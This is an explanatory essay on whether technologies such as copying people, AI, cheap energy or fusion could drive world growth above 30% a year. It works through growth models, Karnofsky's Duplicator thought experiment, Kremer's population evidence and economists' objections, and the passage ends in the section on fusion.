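# Technologies that could cause explosive economic growth, and the case for automated labour

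## What explosive growth means and what makes economies grow

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. World output now grows by about 3% a year. Explosive growth would mean world output growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast. World output has never grown anything like that fast. People who take the possibility seriously usually have particular technologies in mind, such as very cheap energy, factories that build more factories, copies of people, or artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the work people now do. Judging whether any of these could cause explosive growth requires a few ideas from growth economics.

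### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that world output equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, since whatever anyone spends becomes somebody's income. So output doubles if either the population or average income doubles while the other stays the same. Historically, growth has come from both. Improvements in quality also raise output, so making a phone worth twice as much adds as much to output as making a second phone.

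Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to everything the earlier years added. A growth rate is therefore easier to understand as a doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double at that rate, than as a percentage. For small rates, the doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 30 years |
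|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 9% | 8 years | 2.4 | 13 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4.0 | 66 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | 2,600 |

The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The 30% threshold for explosive growth comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the full study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that Davidson's summary is based on. Davidson notes that Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

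Others use different thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, used 20–30% a year as the threshold for what Cotra called transformative AI. Some economists use the word "explosive" with no percentage in mind. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) defines growth as explosive when it feeds on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating. Growth can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. An economy that settled at a steady 35% a year would pass the 30% test without accelerating, while one whose growth rose from 3% to 4% to 5% would be accelerating and still be decades from 30%.

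### The record so far

For most of history there was almost no growth. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2016) reports that income per person in Western Europe and the United States combined was about 590 dollars in the year 1 and 1,240 in 1820, measured in 1990 dollars, so it roughly doubled in eighteen centuries. It grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, then by 1.24% until 1900 and by 1.94% until 2006. Davidson cites estimates that ten thousand years ago world output took about 3,000 years to double, and adds that the data are highly uncertain, though growth was clearly far slower then.

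Then the acceleration stopped, at least among the richest countries. US income per person grew by 2.03% a year between 1870 and 2007 and never strayed from that path for long. Even the Great Depression, which cut income per person by nearly a fifth in four years, had little visible effect a decade later. Income also stayed close to this path through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors, the internet and the smartphone, which Jones (2025) lists in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve.

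Economic growth accelerated over the long run, but its rate has been steady for the past 150 years. Economists dispute what caused the acceleration, and Davidson's case for explosive growth relies partly on one explanation of it. But one world-changing technology after another has failed to change the growth rate in those 150 years, which is a serious reason to doubt that the next one will. Anyone arguing for explosive growth has to explain what would be different.

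### What goes into output

Economists usually start from a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to what goes into it. A common version is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Capital here means produced inputs, such as machines, buildings and computer chips, and not money. Take an economy with 1,000 workers, 1,000 machines and A equal to 1. It produces 1,000 units a year. Double the workers and the machines together and output doubles to 2,000. Double only the machines and output rises to 1,260. To reach 2,000 with extra machines alone, the economy needs 8,000 of them, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it and adds less than the one before.

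Raising A by 10% raises output by 10% with the same workers and machines. The usual name for A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody observes it directly. Economists measure output, labour and capital, and TFP is whatever growth is left over, which is why one of them called it a measure of our ignorance. The leftover is very large. US output per hour grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, and Jones assigns 2.0 points of that to TFP, 0.3 to changes in the workforce such as more schooling, and only 0.1 to capital. (This way of counting gives technology the credit for machines that firms add because technology has improved, so it does not mean that machines hardly matter.)

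If firms compete and pay each input what it adds to output, the exponent on labour equals the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The exponent is set at two-thirds because the labour share in the United States averaged 65.8% between 1948 and 2000, though it had fallen to 61.3% by 2012.

The formula leaves out land, ores and other natural resources. An input that nobody can increase, such as land, is called a fixed factor. Resources currently earn less than 5% of income, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), so leaving them out causes little error when describing the recent past. It could cause much more in an economy a hundred times larger.

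### When one input cannot replace another

A haulage firm with ten trucks and ten drivers would deliver nothing extra if it bought ninety more trucks, because a truck cannot do a driver's job. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is close to zero for trucks and drivers, but very high for two brands of diesel.

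The most important value of the elasticity of substitution is 1. Below it, no amount of one input can make up for a scarcity of the other. The table below shows the effect of adding machines to an economy with 100 workers, with machines and workers given equal weight.

| σ | Output with 100 machines | With 1,000 machines | With 1,000,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 182 | 200 |
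| 1 | 100 | 316 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 433 | 255,000 |

At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 200, no matter how many machines the economy has. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but each extra machine adds less than the last. At σ = 2, the amount each extra machine adds no longer shrinks towards zero, and output eventually grows roughly in proportion to the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek put the current value of σ for capital and labour at no more than 1. Much of the debate about explosive growth is about whether some technology could raise it.

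The same arithmetic applies to tasks. If a product needs many steps that are poor substitutes for each other, the slowest step, which economists call a weak link, limits how fast the product can be made. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a desktop computer. It has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

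### Why workers are not like machines

Suppose that in the earlier economy, with 1,000 workers and 1,000 machines, one unit of output can become one new machine. People save a fifth of what they produce, and one machine in twenty wears out each year. In the first year the economy builds 200 machines and loses 50, so its capital grows by 15%. Growth then slows, because output rises more slowly than the number of machines, while the number wearing out each year rises in proportion. By the time there are 8,000 machines, the economy produces 2,000 units and saves 400, which is just enough to replace the 400 machines that wear out, so growth stops with output at only twice its starting level.

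Davidson makes the same point with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the people who would gain most from them would raise world output. The next billion would help somewhat. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because nobody would be left to use them.

The boom stops because the number of workers is fixed. Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that its stock grows when output grows, because people can spend output on making more of it. Labour was accumulable too for most of history, because more food meant more surviving children. Since about 1880, though, people in the richer countries have chosen smaller families even as their incomes rose. A society that becomes twice as rich now buys twice as many machines but does not have twice as many children, and any extra children would take some twenty years to start work. More output still creates more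 of the inputs that produce output, a cycle known as a feedback loop, but today this happens only through capital and the effect soon weakens.

### Level effects and growth effects

The doubling in that example is a level effect, meaning a one-off rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Most improvements, including very good ones, have level effects. If all software became free, for example, the US would get richer once. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The same post reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which machines take over all cognitive work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The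 rise is that small because weak links hold back the rest of the economy.

A level effect can be impossible to tell from a growth effect while it is under way. Suppose an economy is growing at 2% a year and a new technology adds 20% to output, spread evenly over ten years. Measured growth rises to 3.9% for that decade. After eight years of nearly doubled growth, an observer might well conclude that the increase was permanent, but two years later growth falls back to 2%. Fifty years after the start, the economy is 3.2 times its original size, compared with 6.7 times if growth had stayed at 3.9%.

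Something like this may already have happened. US output per hour grew by 1.6% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by 3.0% until 2000 and 2.7% until 2007, as computers and the internet spread. From 2007 to 2013, growth fell back to 1.7% a year. The example is ambiguous. Jones blames the financial crisis for much of the later weakness, but some economists date the slowdown in TFP to 2003, well before the crisis.

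Even 30% growth for a decade would not prove a growth effect. A technology that caused a one-time tenfold rise in output over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3%, would give annual growth of just under 30%. Growth would then return to 3%, even though the world would have changed beyond recognition.

### Ideas, and why they get harder to find

If adding more machines gives only a level effect, something else must have kept incomes rising for 150 years, and the standard answer is new ideas. As Jones explains in his talk, making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but one new idea can help any number of people at the same time.

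Ideas take people to find them, however, and the search gets harder. Economists often write the growth rate of technology as

growth of A = c × R × A^(−β)

where R is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β is the strength of diminishing returns to research, or how fast new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β were 0, a research team of constant size would raise technology by the same percentage every year for ever. If β is 1, then once technology has doubled the same team manages only half the percentage growth it used to; if β is 2, only a quarter. Steady progress therefore needs a growing number of researchers. With β at 2, keeping technology growing by 1% a year takes about 2% more researchers every year.

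Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this on data from industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Everywhere they looked, they found that research effort had risen substantially while results per researcher had fallen sharply. Clancy reviews this literature and presents further evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

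The direction seems well established, but the size of β is much less certain, because research effort and the ideas it produces are both hard to measure. Official research figures leave out a lot of what an economist would call research. Walmart, for example, reports none. Patents are a poor count of ideas, since US inventors received about as many in 1985 as in 1915, and the number has risen sharply since then without a matching rise in growth.

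The fact that new ideas are getting harder to find also helps to explain why growth has stayed near 2% a year. In Jones's account, growth would have fallen below 2% without inventions such as electricity and the computer, which is why they did not raise it above that rate. Each big invention took over as the gains from an earlier one ran out, while a growing number of researchers looked for the next. Jones does not conclude that this pattern must continue, and leans towards thinking that AI could change things profoundly within 25 years. But the account also implies that growth will slow if the number of researchers stops rising, as population forecasts suggest it will. In 2021 Davidson gave at least a 10% chance to explosive growth by 2100, and at least a 25% chance to the world economy doubling only every fifty years or so by then.

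## The Duplicator: what copying people would do to an economy

A boom in machines fades because the number of workers stays the same. In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if an economy could make workers too. The machine in the title comes from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in and two identical people walk out. Unlike an ordinary clone, the copy starts as an adult with the original's memories and skills. People can make as many copies as they like, though each one costs something.

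Karnofsky uses the machine to make two claims. The first is that talent would stop being scarce. Much of today's economy revolves around people nobody else can replace, such as the head of Google or Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They have far more demands on their time than they can meet, and many others work to save them time. Copies of Doudna could follow up every idea the original has no time for, and some could retrain as physicists or chemists. The gain might be very large, but by itself it would be a level effect, because once every laboratory that wants a Doudna has one, the next copy adds little.

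The other claim is about growth, and it would hold even if the machine could copy only people of average ability. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more copies, who have more ideas. Karnofsky argues that this loop used to drive the world economy, that it broke when richer people began to have fewer children, and that the Duplicator would restore it.

### The example, year by year

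Karnofsky illustrates the loop with an economy of 100 people, who each produce one unit of output a year. For every 10 units they produce, they can make one more copy. They also have five new ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5%.

In the first year, 100 people make ten copies. In the second, the 110 people produce 1.05 units each, for a total of 115.5, which lets them make eleven or twelve more copies. If the number of ideas grows in proportion to the population, the 110 people have 5.5 ideas instead of five. The table shows the results of applying the same rules for twenty years.

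| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 16% |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 21% |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 38% |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.9 | 6,429 | 146% |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 6,352 | 8.1 billion | 400,000-fold |

For the first few years, this looks like an ordinary healthy economy. The rules never change, but growth passes 30% in year 9, and about ten years later the figures are no longer meaningful.

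To show that the loop is responsible, Karnofsky also ran a version in which the population grows at a steady rate regardless of output. It ran for about a thousand years without producing a number too big for the spreadsheet. That result depends on the growth rate, but even if the population grows by 10% every year, its starting rate in the original example, output in year 20 is only about 6,500 units, less than a millionth of what it is with the loop.

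Even so, growth in this version speeds up, reaching 44% a year by year 20. This happens because ideas in the example always stay equally easy to find, so a bigger population always means faster progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find, and Davidson takes from their data a figure equivalent to β = 3.1 for how fast that happens. Adding this figure to the example gives a fairer test.

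| Population | Ideas | Output in year 20 | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with output | No harder to find | 8.1 billion | 400,000-fold a year |
| Grows 10% a year | No harder to find | 6,500 | 44% and rising |
| Grows with output | Harder (β = 3.1) | 3,400 | 30% and rising |
| Grows 10% a year | Harder (β = 3.1) | 1,250 | 14% and levelling off |

Once ideas get harder to find, the economy with fixed-rate population growth settles into steady growth of about 13% a year, mostly from having more people. With the loop, the growth rate keeps rising, though much more slowly than in Karnofsky's version, and doesn't pass 30% until year 21.

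### When something stays fixed

In Karnofsky's example, twice as many people produce twice as much. That cannot be right for ever, because people also need land, minerals and energy. Suppose output is

Y = A × N^α

where N is the number of people, A is technology and α is less than 1. The missing part of the exponent, 1 − α, is the share of income that goes to the fixed factor. If α is 0.95, doubling the population raises output by 93%.

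Now suppose each copy costs a fixed amount, c, to sustain each year, and that people go on making copies until output only just covers the cost. Then

A × N^α = c × N, which gives N = (A/c)^(1/(1−α)).

So if technology improves by 1%, the economy can support about 1/(1−α)% more people. The research equation needs one addition, a number λ for the return to more researchers. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way. Then

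growth of A = k × N^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. Putting the expression for N into this equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A raised to the power λ/(1−α) − β. If that power is positive, each advance makes the next one come faster. If it is negative, each advance slows the next. Growth therefore accelerates when

λ/(1−α) > β.

The left side is the extra research from supporting more people, and the right side is how much harder the next idea has become to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the answer depends on how important the fixed factor is.

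| Fixed factor's share | People supported once technology doubles | Growth rate of technology once it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | A million times as many | 120,000 times higher |
| 20% | 32 times as many | 3.7 times higher |
| 33% | 8 times as many | 5% lower |
| 50% | 4 times as many | 53% lower |

Growth would be explosive if natural resources earned less than about 32% of income. They earn less than 5% today, so a modern economy with a Duplicator would be well below the threshold. An economy in which land took a third of income would be just above it, and its growth would slowly decline. A smaller λ would not change these results by much, because the data show how fast research effort has to grow to keep technology growing steadily, which depends on the ratio of β to λ. If λ is a half, then β is about 1.55.

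The figures in the first row are absurd because the derivation assumes that the population adjusts at once to whatever technology can support. When a single doubling of technology makes room for a million times as many people, growth is limited by how quickly the economy can make the copies and build the homes and tools they need, rather than by ideas.

The fixed factor's share also might not stay at 5%, although this production function holds it constant however many people there are. If people are poor substitutes for land or energy (σ below 1), the share rises as copies multiply, and the condition eventually fails. Karnofsky accepts that growth must end eventually, since the galaxy contains a finite number of atoms, but thinks the economy could be doubling every year or even every month before then.

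In this version, output per copy stays at c, the cost of keeping a copy going, while total output grows explosively. Karnofsky does not claim that a Duplicator would make people better off. It might end material need, or it might start a race in which people copy themselves as fast as they can in the hope of taking over the population.

### The loop in population history

Something like this loop may already have operated for most of human history, which is the best reason to take it seriously. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, set out a model close to the one above, in which better technology feeds more people, population grows until income per person is back where it started, and more people make more inventions. In the simplest version, where ideas never get harder to find, the population growth rate should be proportional to population size. Kremer compared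 this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. The last column below applies the slope Kremer found, about 0.52 percentage points of growth for each billion people.

| Year | World population | Growth a year in the following period | Growth if proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
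| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

That is a remarkably good fit for one number, though the recent periods of fast growth strongly influence it. A straight line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates when every period counts equally, but 62% when the long early periods are given more weight.

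A correlation over time also doesn't show what caused what. Kremer looked for evidence in places that had no contact with each other, because modern countries share inventions. Belgium, he points out, is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If population drives invention, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions.

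By 1500 the Old World was the most technologically advanced region, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. Australia came third, with people living by hunting and gathering, and Tasmania fourth. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island the population had died out. The chance of four regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The test is ingenious, but five cases are very few, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain the same order. Davidson finds the result persuasive but still lists the search for a better explanation among the questions for further research.

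### Why the loop broke

If a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of past world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. World population was doubling about every 30 years at the time. On their curve, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

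The exact date was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and it passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. But the curve's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

Kremer's fuller model includes this change, which demographers call the demographic transition. Population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually grows faster and incomes rise. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean that parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) presents a model with the same sequence, in which living standards barely change for thousands of years and then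 rise rapidly. As Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, new ideas about growing wheat or raising sheep once led to more people, but in the last century or so they have led to higher living standards instead.

Davidson describes a later version of Charles Jones's model with two limits on population growth, both of which the Duplicator would remove. The first is that people who earn more prefer working to having another child. The second is that each child takes up a fixed amount of a parent's time, which would cap the birth rate even without that preference.

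Davidson thinks acceleration more likely ended because of the demographic transition than because ideas became too hard to find. The models Davidson examined accelerate when population responds to output, whether β is 0.5, an estimate from ancient data, or about 3. They settle into steady growth over the same range when population grows at a fixed rate. The argument is sound for a modern economy but shakier for the farming societies it is meant to apply to. Kremer gives about a third as a generous estimate of land's share of income in such societies, and if β is 3.1, that share is just past the point at which acceleration stops.

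### Extrapolating the acceleration

Roodman (2026), in a paper first circulated in 2020, modelled world output much as von Foerster had modelled population, but with far more care. His model allows for random shocks, so it gives a range of outcomes for each date instead of a single value. Most of the historical estimates fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of that range. Projected forwards, the model makes an explosion of world output "all but inevitable", with 2047 as the median year.

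The date is hard to take literally because the model's median for growth in 2020 was 7%, more than twice the actual rate. Davidson reports that world output from 1990 to 2019 repeatedly fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions. French income per person has been below the model's median at every observation since 1870. Davidson built a variant that starts from today's growth rate and projects future growth from how much the rate has tended to rise each time the economy expanded by 60%. This moved the median year for the start of explosive growth from 2043 to 2082. The 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, which is too wide to show much more than that growth has risen before and could rise again.

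Davidson's own probabilities depend much more on whether anything will replace the missing link between higher output and more workers. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at at least 10%, after multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that explosive growth then follows. In an appendix, Davidson gave a best guess of about 30%, but said it might have been 15% or 60% on another day. The estimate without such AI was 2%, because few other technologies seemed able to make the number of minds grow with output.

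Karnofsky prompted Davidson's study, and Roodman was a colleague of both at Open Philanthropy. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among three separate groups.

### Did growth accelerate smoothly?

All of this relies on estimates of how many people lived, and how much they produced, thousands of years ago. The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that these estimates are reliable enough. Davidson reports that Garfinkel thinks the record fits a single slow step up in growth between about 1500 and 1900 at least as well as it fits a long acceleration. Davidson concedes that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600. Moving all the early figures to the top or bottom of their plausible ranges hardly changes Roodman's forecast, but the forecast is still unreliable if it depends on a long acceleration that didn't happen.

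The economist Robin Hanson instead reads the record of economic growth as a sequence of separate growth modes. Growth is steady within each mode and much faster in the next. On this reading, there is no smooth curve to extrapolate, and the last jump is only a weak guide to when another will come.

There is little evidence to decide between these accounts. Kremer's isolated regions support the loop, because they had already diverged by 1500. But growth around the industrial revolution was faster than Roodman's model can easily explain, which suggests that something other than a larger population contributed.

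A long period of constant growth is compatible with the idea that more people bring faster progress. Between 5000 BC and 1600 the population rose about a hundredfold, from 5 million to 545 million, and on Garfinkel's reading growth did not speed up. If land takes a third of income and β is about 3, the two sides of the condition for explosion cancel, and growth stays roughly constant however large the population gets. That may be a coincidence, but it means that someone can reject a smooth ancient acceleration and still accept that a Duplicator would cause one today, when fixed resources take under 5% of income instead of a third.

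Davidson notes that neither Garfinkel's step-change view of past growth nor Hanson's series of growth modes rules out explosive growth. Anyone who accepts that growth has sped up before needs a reason to think it will not do so again.

### An economist's objections

The most useful criticism of Davidson's report came from one of its reviewers. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, praises the report's clarity and then explains why 30% growth still seems very unlikely. (Benjamin Jones has written on AI and growth with Charles Jones, but is a different economist.)

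Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise is conceivable. Benjamin Jones replies that the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History does show that growth can rise by about three percentage points. At 30% a year, incomes would be about 1,000 times higher after 25 years. American incomes today are only about 100 times the level at which people starve, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all previous history.

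Davidson's reply imagines two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen tenfold and might do so again. The other says that history shows a rise of only 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years is too strange to contemplate. The second economist would have been wrong, so the analogy is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth out of hand, though it gives no positive reason to expect it. Davidson also points out that most early progress went into feeding more people rather than raising incomes, so comparing incomes alone understates how far humanity had already come. Benjamin Jones accepted that, and allowed that 30% growth for about a decade was more plausible than sustained 30% growth, which would multiply incomes 250 billion times in a century.

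Benjamin Jones and Davidson did not settle their disagreement about bottlenecks. Jones calculates that if AI did half of all tasks infinitely well, income would rise by just 50%, because the other half would limit it. Davidson makes the same calculation and finds that output would quadruple. The difference comes entirely from σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In this kind of model, output rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Davidson uses σ = 2/3, and a gain of 50% implies a σ of about 0.37. Both results are one-time increases in output, not increases in its long-run growth rate.

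This objection has much less force against the Duplicator than against AI. A copied person can do anything the original can, including caring for the sick and fixing a broken window, so no human task is left to be the weak link. Other parts of the review apply in full. More scientists could not speed up an experiment that takes ten years, or do without a particle collider that nobody has built yet. Moving from horses to aeroplanes required airports, factories and new skills, and a comparable change every few years would mean scrapping equipment almost as soon as it was finished. There would also be political opposition from doctors and lawyers to a machine that made unlimited doctors and lawyers, and governments already struggle to manage the job losses that come with 2% growth. Davidson answers that a single country could go ahead alone, and the others would have to follow or watch it dominate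 the world economy. That seems right about whether it would happen eventually, but it leaves open how long the delay might be.

### What a real technology would need

Karnofsky's real interest is in "digital people", meaning simulations of human minds on computers, and in AI that could do human work. Nobody is going to build a Duplicator, but imagining one lets us change one feature at a time and see which ones the explosion depends on. Each change below starts from Karnofsky's original rules, under which growth passes 30% in year 9.

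Copies have to be cheap compared with what they produce for growth to explode early. If each copy costs 100 units instead of 10, the explosion still comes, but growth does not pass 30% until year 36, which is 27 years later.

The copies also have to start work at once. If each one needed twenty years of upbringing and training, as a child does, the economy would still have only its original 100 workers in year 20, and it would produce 253 units instead of 8.1 billion. Even a large rise in birth rates would therefore be a poor substitute for the Duplicator.

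The copies need a broad range of skills to cause explosive growth. A machine that could copy only lawyers would make little further difference once the world had all the legal advice it wanted.

Finally, growth speeds up only if people spend the extra output on more copies. If they spend only a tenth as much of it on copying, this has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the cost of a copy, and the 30% mark again moves to year 36. If they spend all of it on living better, as families in rich countries have largely done since the 1880s, the population stays at 100 and growth stays at 5%.

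## Cheap energy and other cheap inputs

Nobody can build a Duplicator, but many ordinary inventions might speed up growth. In 2020 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and the future, asked *What technologies could cause world GDP doubling times to be <8 years?* Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, which is three times the recent rate but well short of explosive. The contributor excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual work a person can.

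The questioner's list included cheap energy from solar panels or fusion, and cheap raw materials from asteroids, the seabed or automated mines. It also included 3D printing, robots, self-driving vehicles and AI with narrow skills. Other people suggested better management, better government, online teaching and spreading existing technology to poorer countries faster. The questioner thought most of these would be a big deal by ordinary standards but not enough to cause explosive growth. Over two centuries, energy and materials have become far cheaper in the United States, but its growth rate has hardly changed.

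### What a free input is worth

Suppose energy accounts for a tenth of the economy's spending, and that it is a poor substitute for everything else, with σ at 0.5. Then

output = 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/E)

where E is the energy supply, and both E and output are 1 today. More energy shrinks the second term but leaves the 0.9 alone, because that part stands for all the other inputs. Output can therefore never exceed 1/0.9, which is 11% more than it is now.

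| Energy supply (today = 1) | Output (today = 100) | Energy's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 105 | 5% |
| 10 | 110 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 111 | 0% |

In the table, losing nine-tenths of the energy supply nearly halves output, while multiplying the supply by ten adds only 10%. This is why energy can seem more important than its share of spending would suggest. The damage from an oil crisis is therefore poor evidence of how much unlimited energy would raise output.

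Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If an input with share s of output becomes free, and the quantities of the other inputs stay the same, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s). In Charles Jones's software example, where s is 2%, output rises by about 2%. At σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use for most of their calculations, the gain is less than 1%.

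Energy probably costs the world about 7% of its output, and 10% is a generous estimate. Consumers around the world spent 9.9 trillion dollars on energy in 2022, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Strategies for Affordable and Fair Clean Energy Transitions* (2024). That was about a tenth of world output, but prices were very high that year. The total also includes some 3 trillion dollars of taxes, which transfer money to governments without using up resources. Running the energy system, including paying off past investments, costs just over 7 trillion dollars a year.

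| Input that becomes free | Share of output | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (US) | 2% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Natural resources | 5% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 17% |
| Energy, without taxes | 7% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 24% |
| Energy, with taxes | 10% | 4.6% | 11% | 37% |

These are all level effects, and the estimates are a bit too low because the formula leaves out what the people who used to produce the free input could produce elsewhere. If energy cost nothing, the money now spent on oil rigs, power stations and engineers could pay for other things. Allowing for that multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). With energy at 10% and σ at 0.5, the total gain becomes 23% instead of 11%. Spread over twenty years, that would raise world growth from 3% to about 4%, and then growth would fall back.

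Keeping growth at 9% for even one decade requires a level effect that raises output by 76% on top of ordinary growth. At σ = 0.5, the free input would have to account for about a quarter of output, even if everyone who used to produce it moved to other work. Only labour as a whole and capital as a whole account for that much.

### What cheap solar power has done so far

Solar power is the nearest thing to a real experiment in cheap energy. The United Nations reports that electricity from new solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, 41% less than electricity from the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Solar electricity had cost about ten times as much in 2010. Between 2015 and 2024, annual renewable electricity generation grew by 81%, compared with 13% for fossil fuels. In 2025 solar became the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply for the first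 time, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

World economic growth did not speed up. It averaged 3.4% a year from 2010 until the pandemic and was 3.2% in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand accelerates, with electricity leading the way*.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a visible effect on growth was always unlikely. Electricity accounts for about 35% of what consumers spend on energy, or about 3.5% of world output. If generation is half of the bill, and all of it became 41% cheaper, the one-time saving would be about 0.7% of world output. Spread over fifteen years, that would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth. In practice, solar still supplies a small part of the world's energy, and storing its power for the night adds to the cost.

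The United Nations also describes solar, wind and electric vehicles as being in a "virtuous cycle", in which lower costs lead to wider use, which lowers costs further. This cycle works only within one industry, unlike the similar feedback loop behind the Duplicator. The rest of the economy gains only as much as cheaper energy is worth to it, and the cycle can add little more once energy is nearly free.

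### Fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei to release energy. Its electricity could still be expensive, even though the fuel would cost very little per unit of electricity. Sunlight is free, but somebody has to pay for the panels, land and cables that solar power needs. Today's nuclear plants also spend little on fuel. Their electricity is expensive mainly because the plants are expensive to build, and a fusion plant would be at least as complicated.

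Fusion power would also take a long time to have much effect on the economy. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers delivered. The fuel released 3.15 megajoules and the lasers delivered 2.05, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, will not generate electricity. Under a 2024 plan, its managers intend to begin experiments in 2034 and use full-strength fuel from 2039. Private companies have set earlier dates. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems has announced a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. Meeting the world's present demand for electricity would take roughly 10,000 plants of that size.

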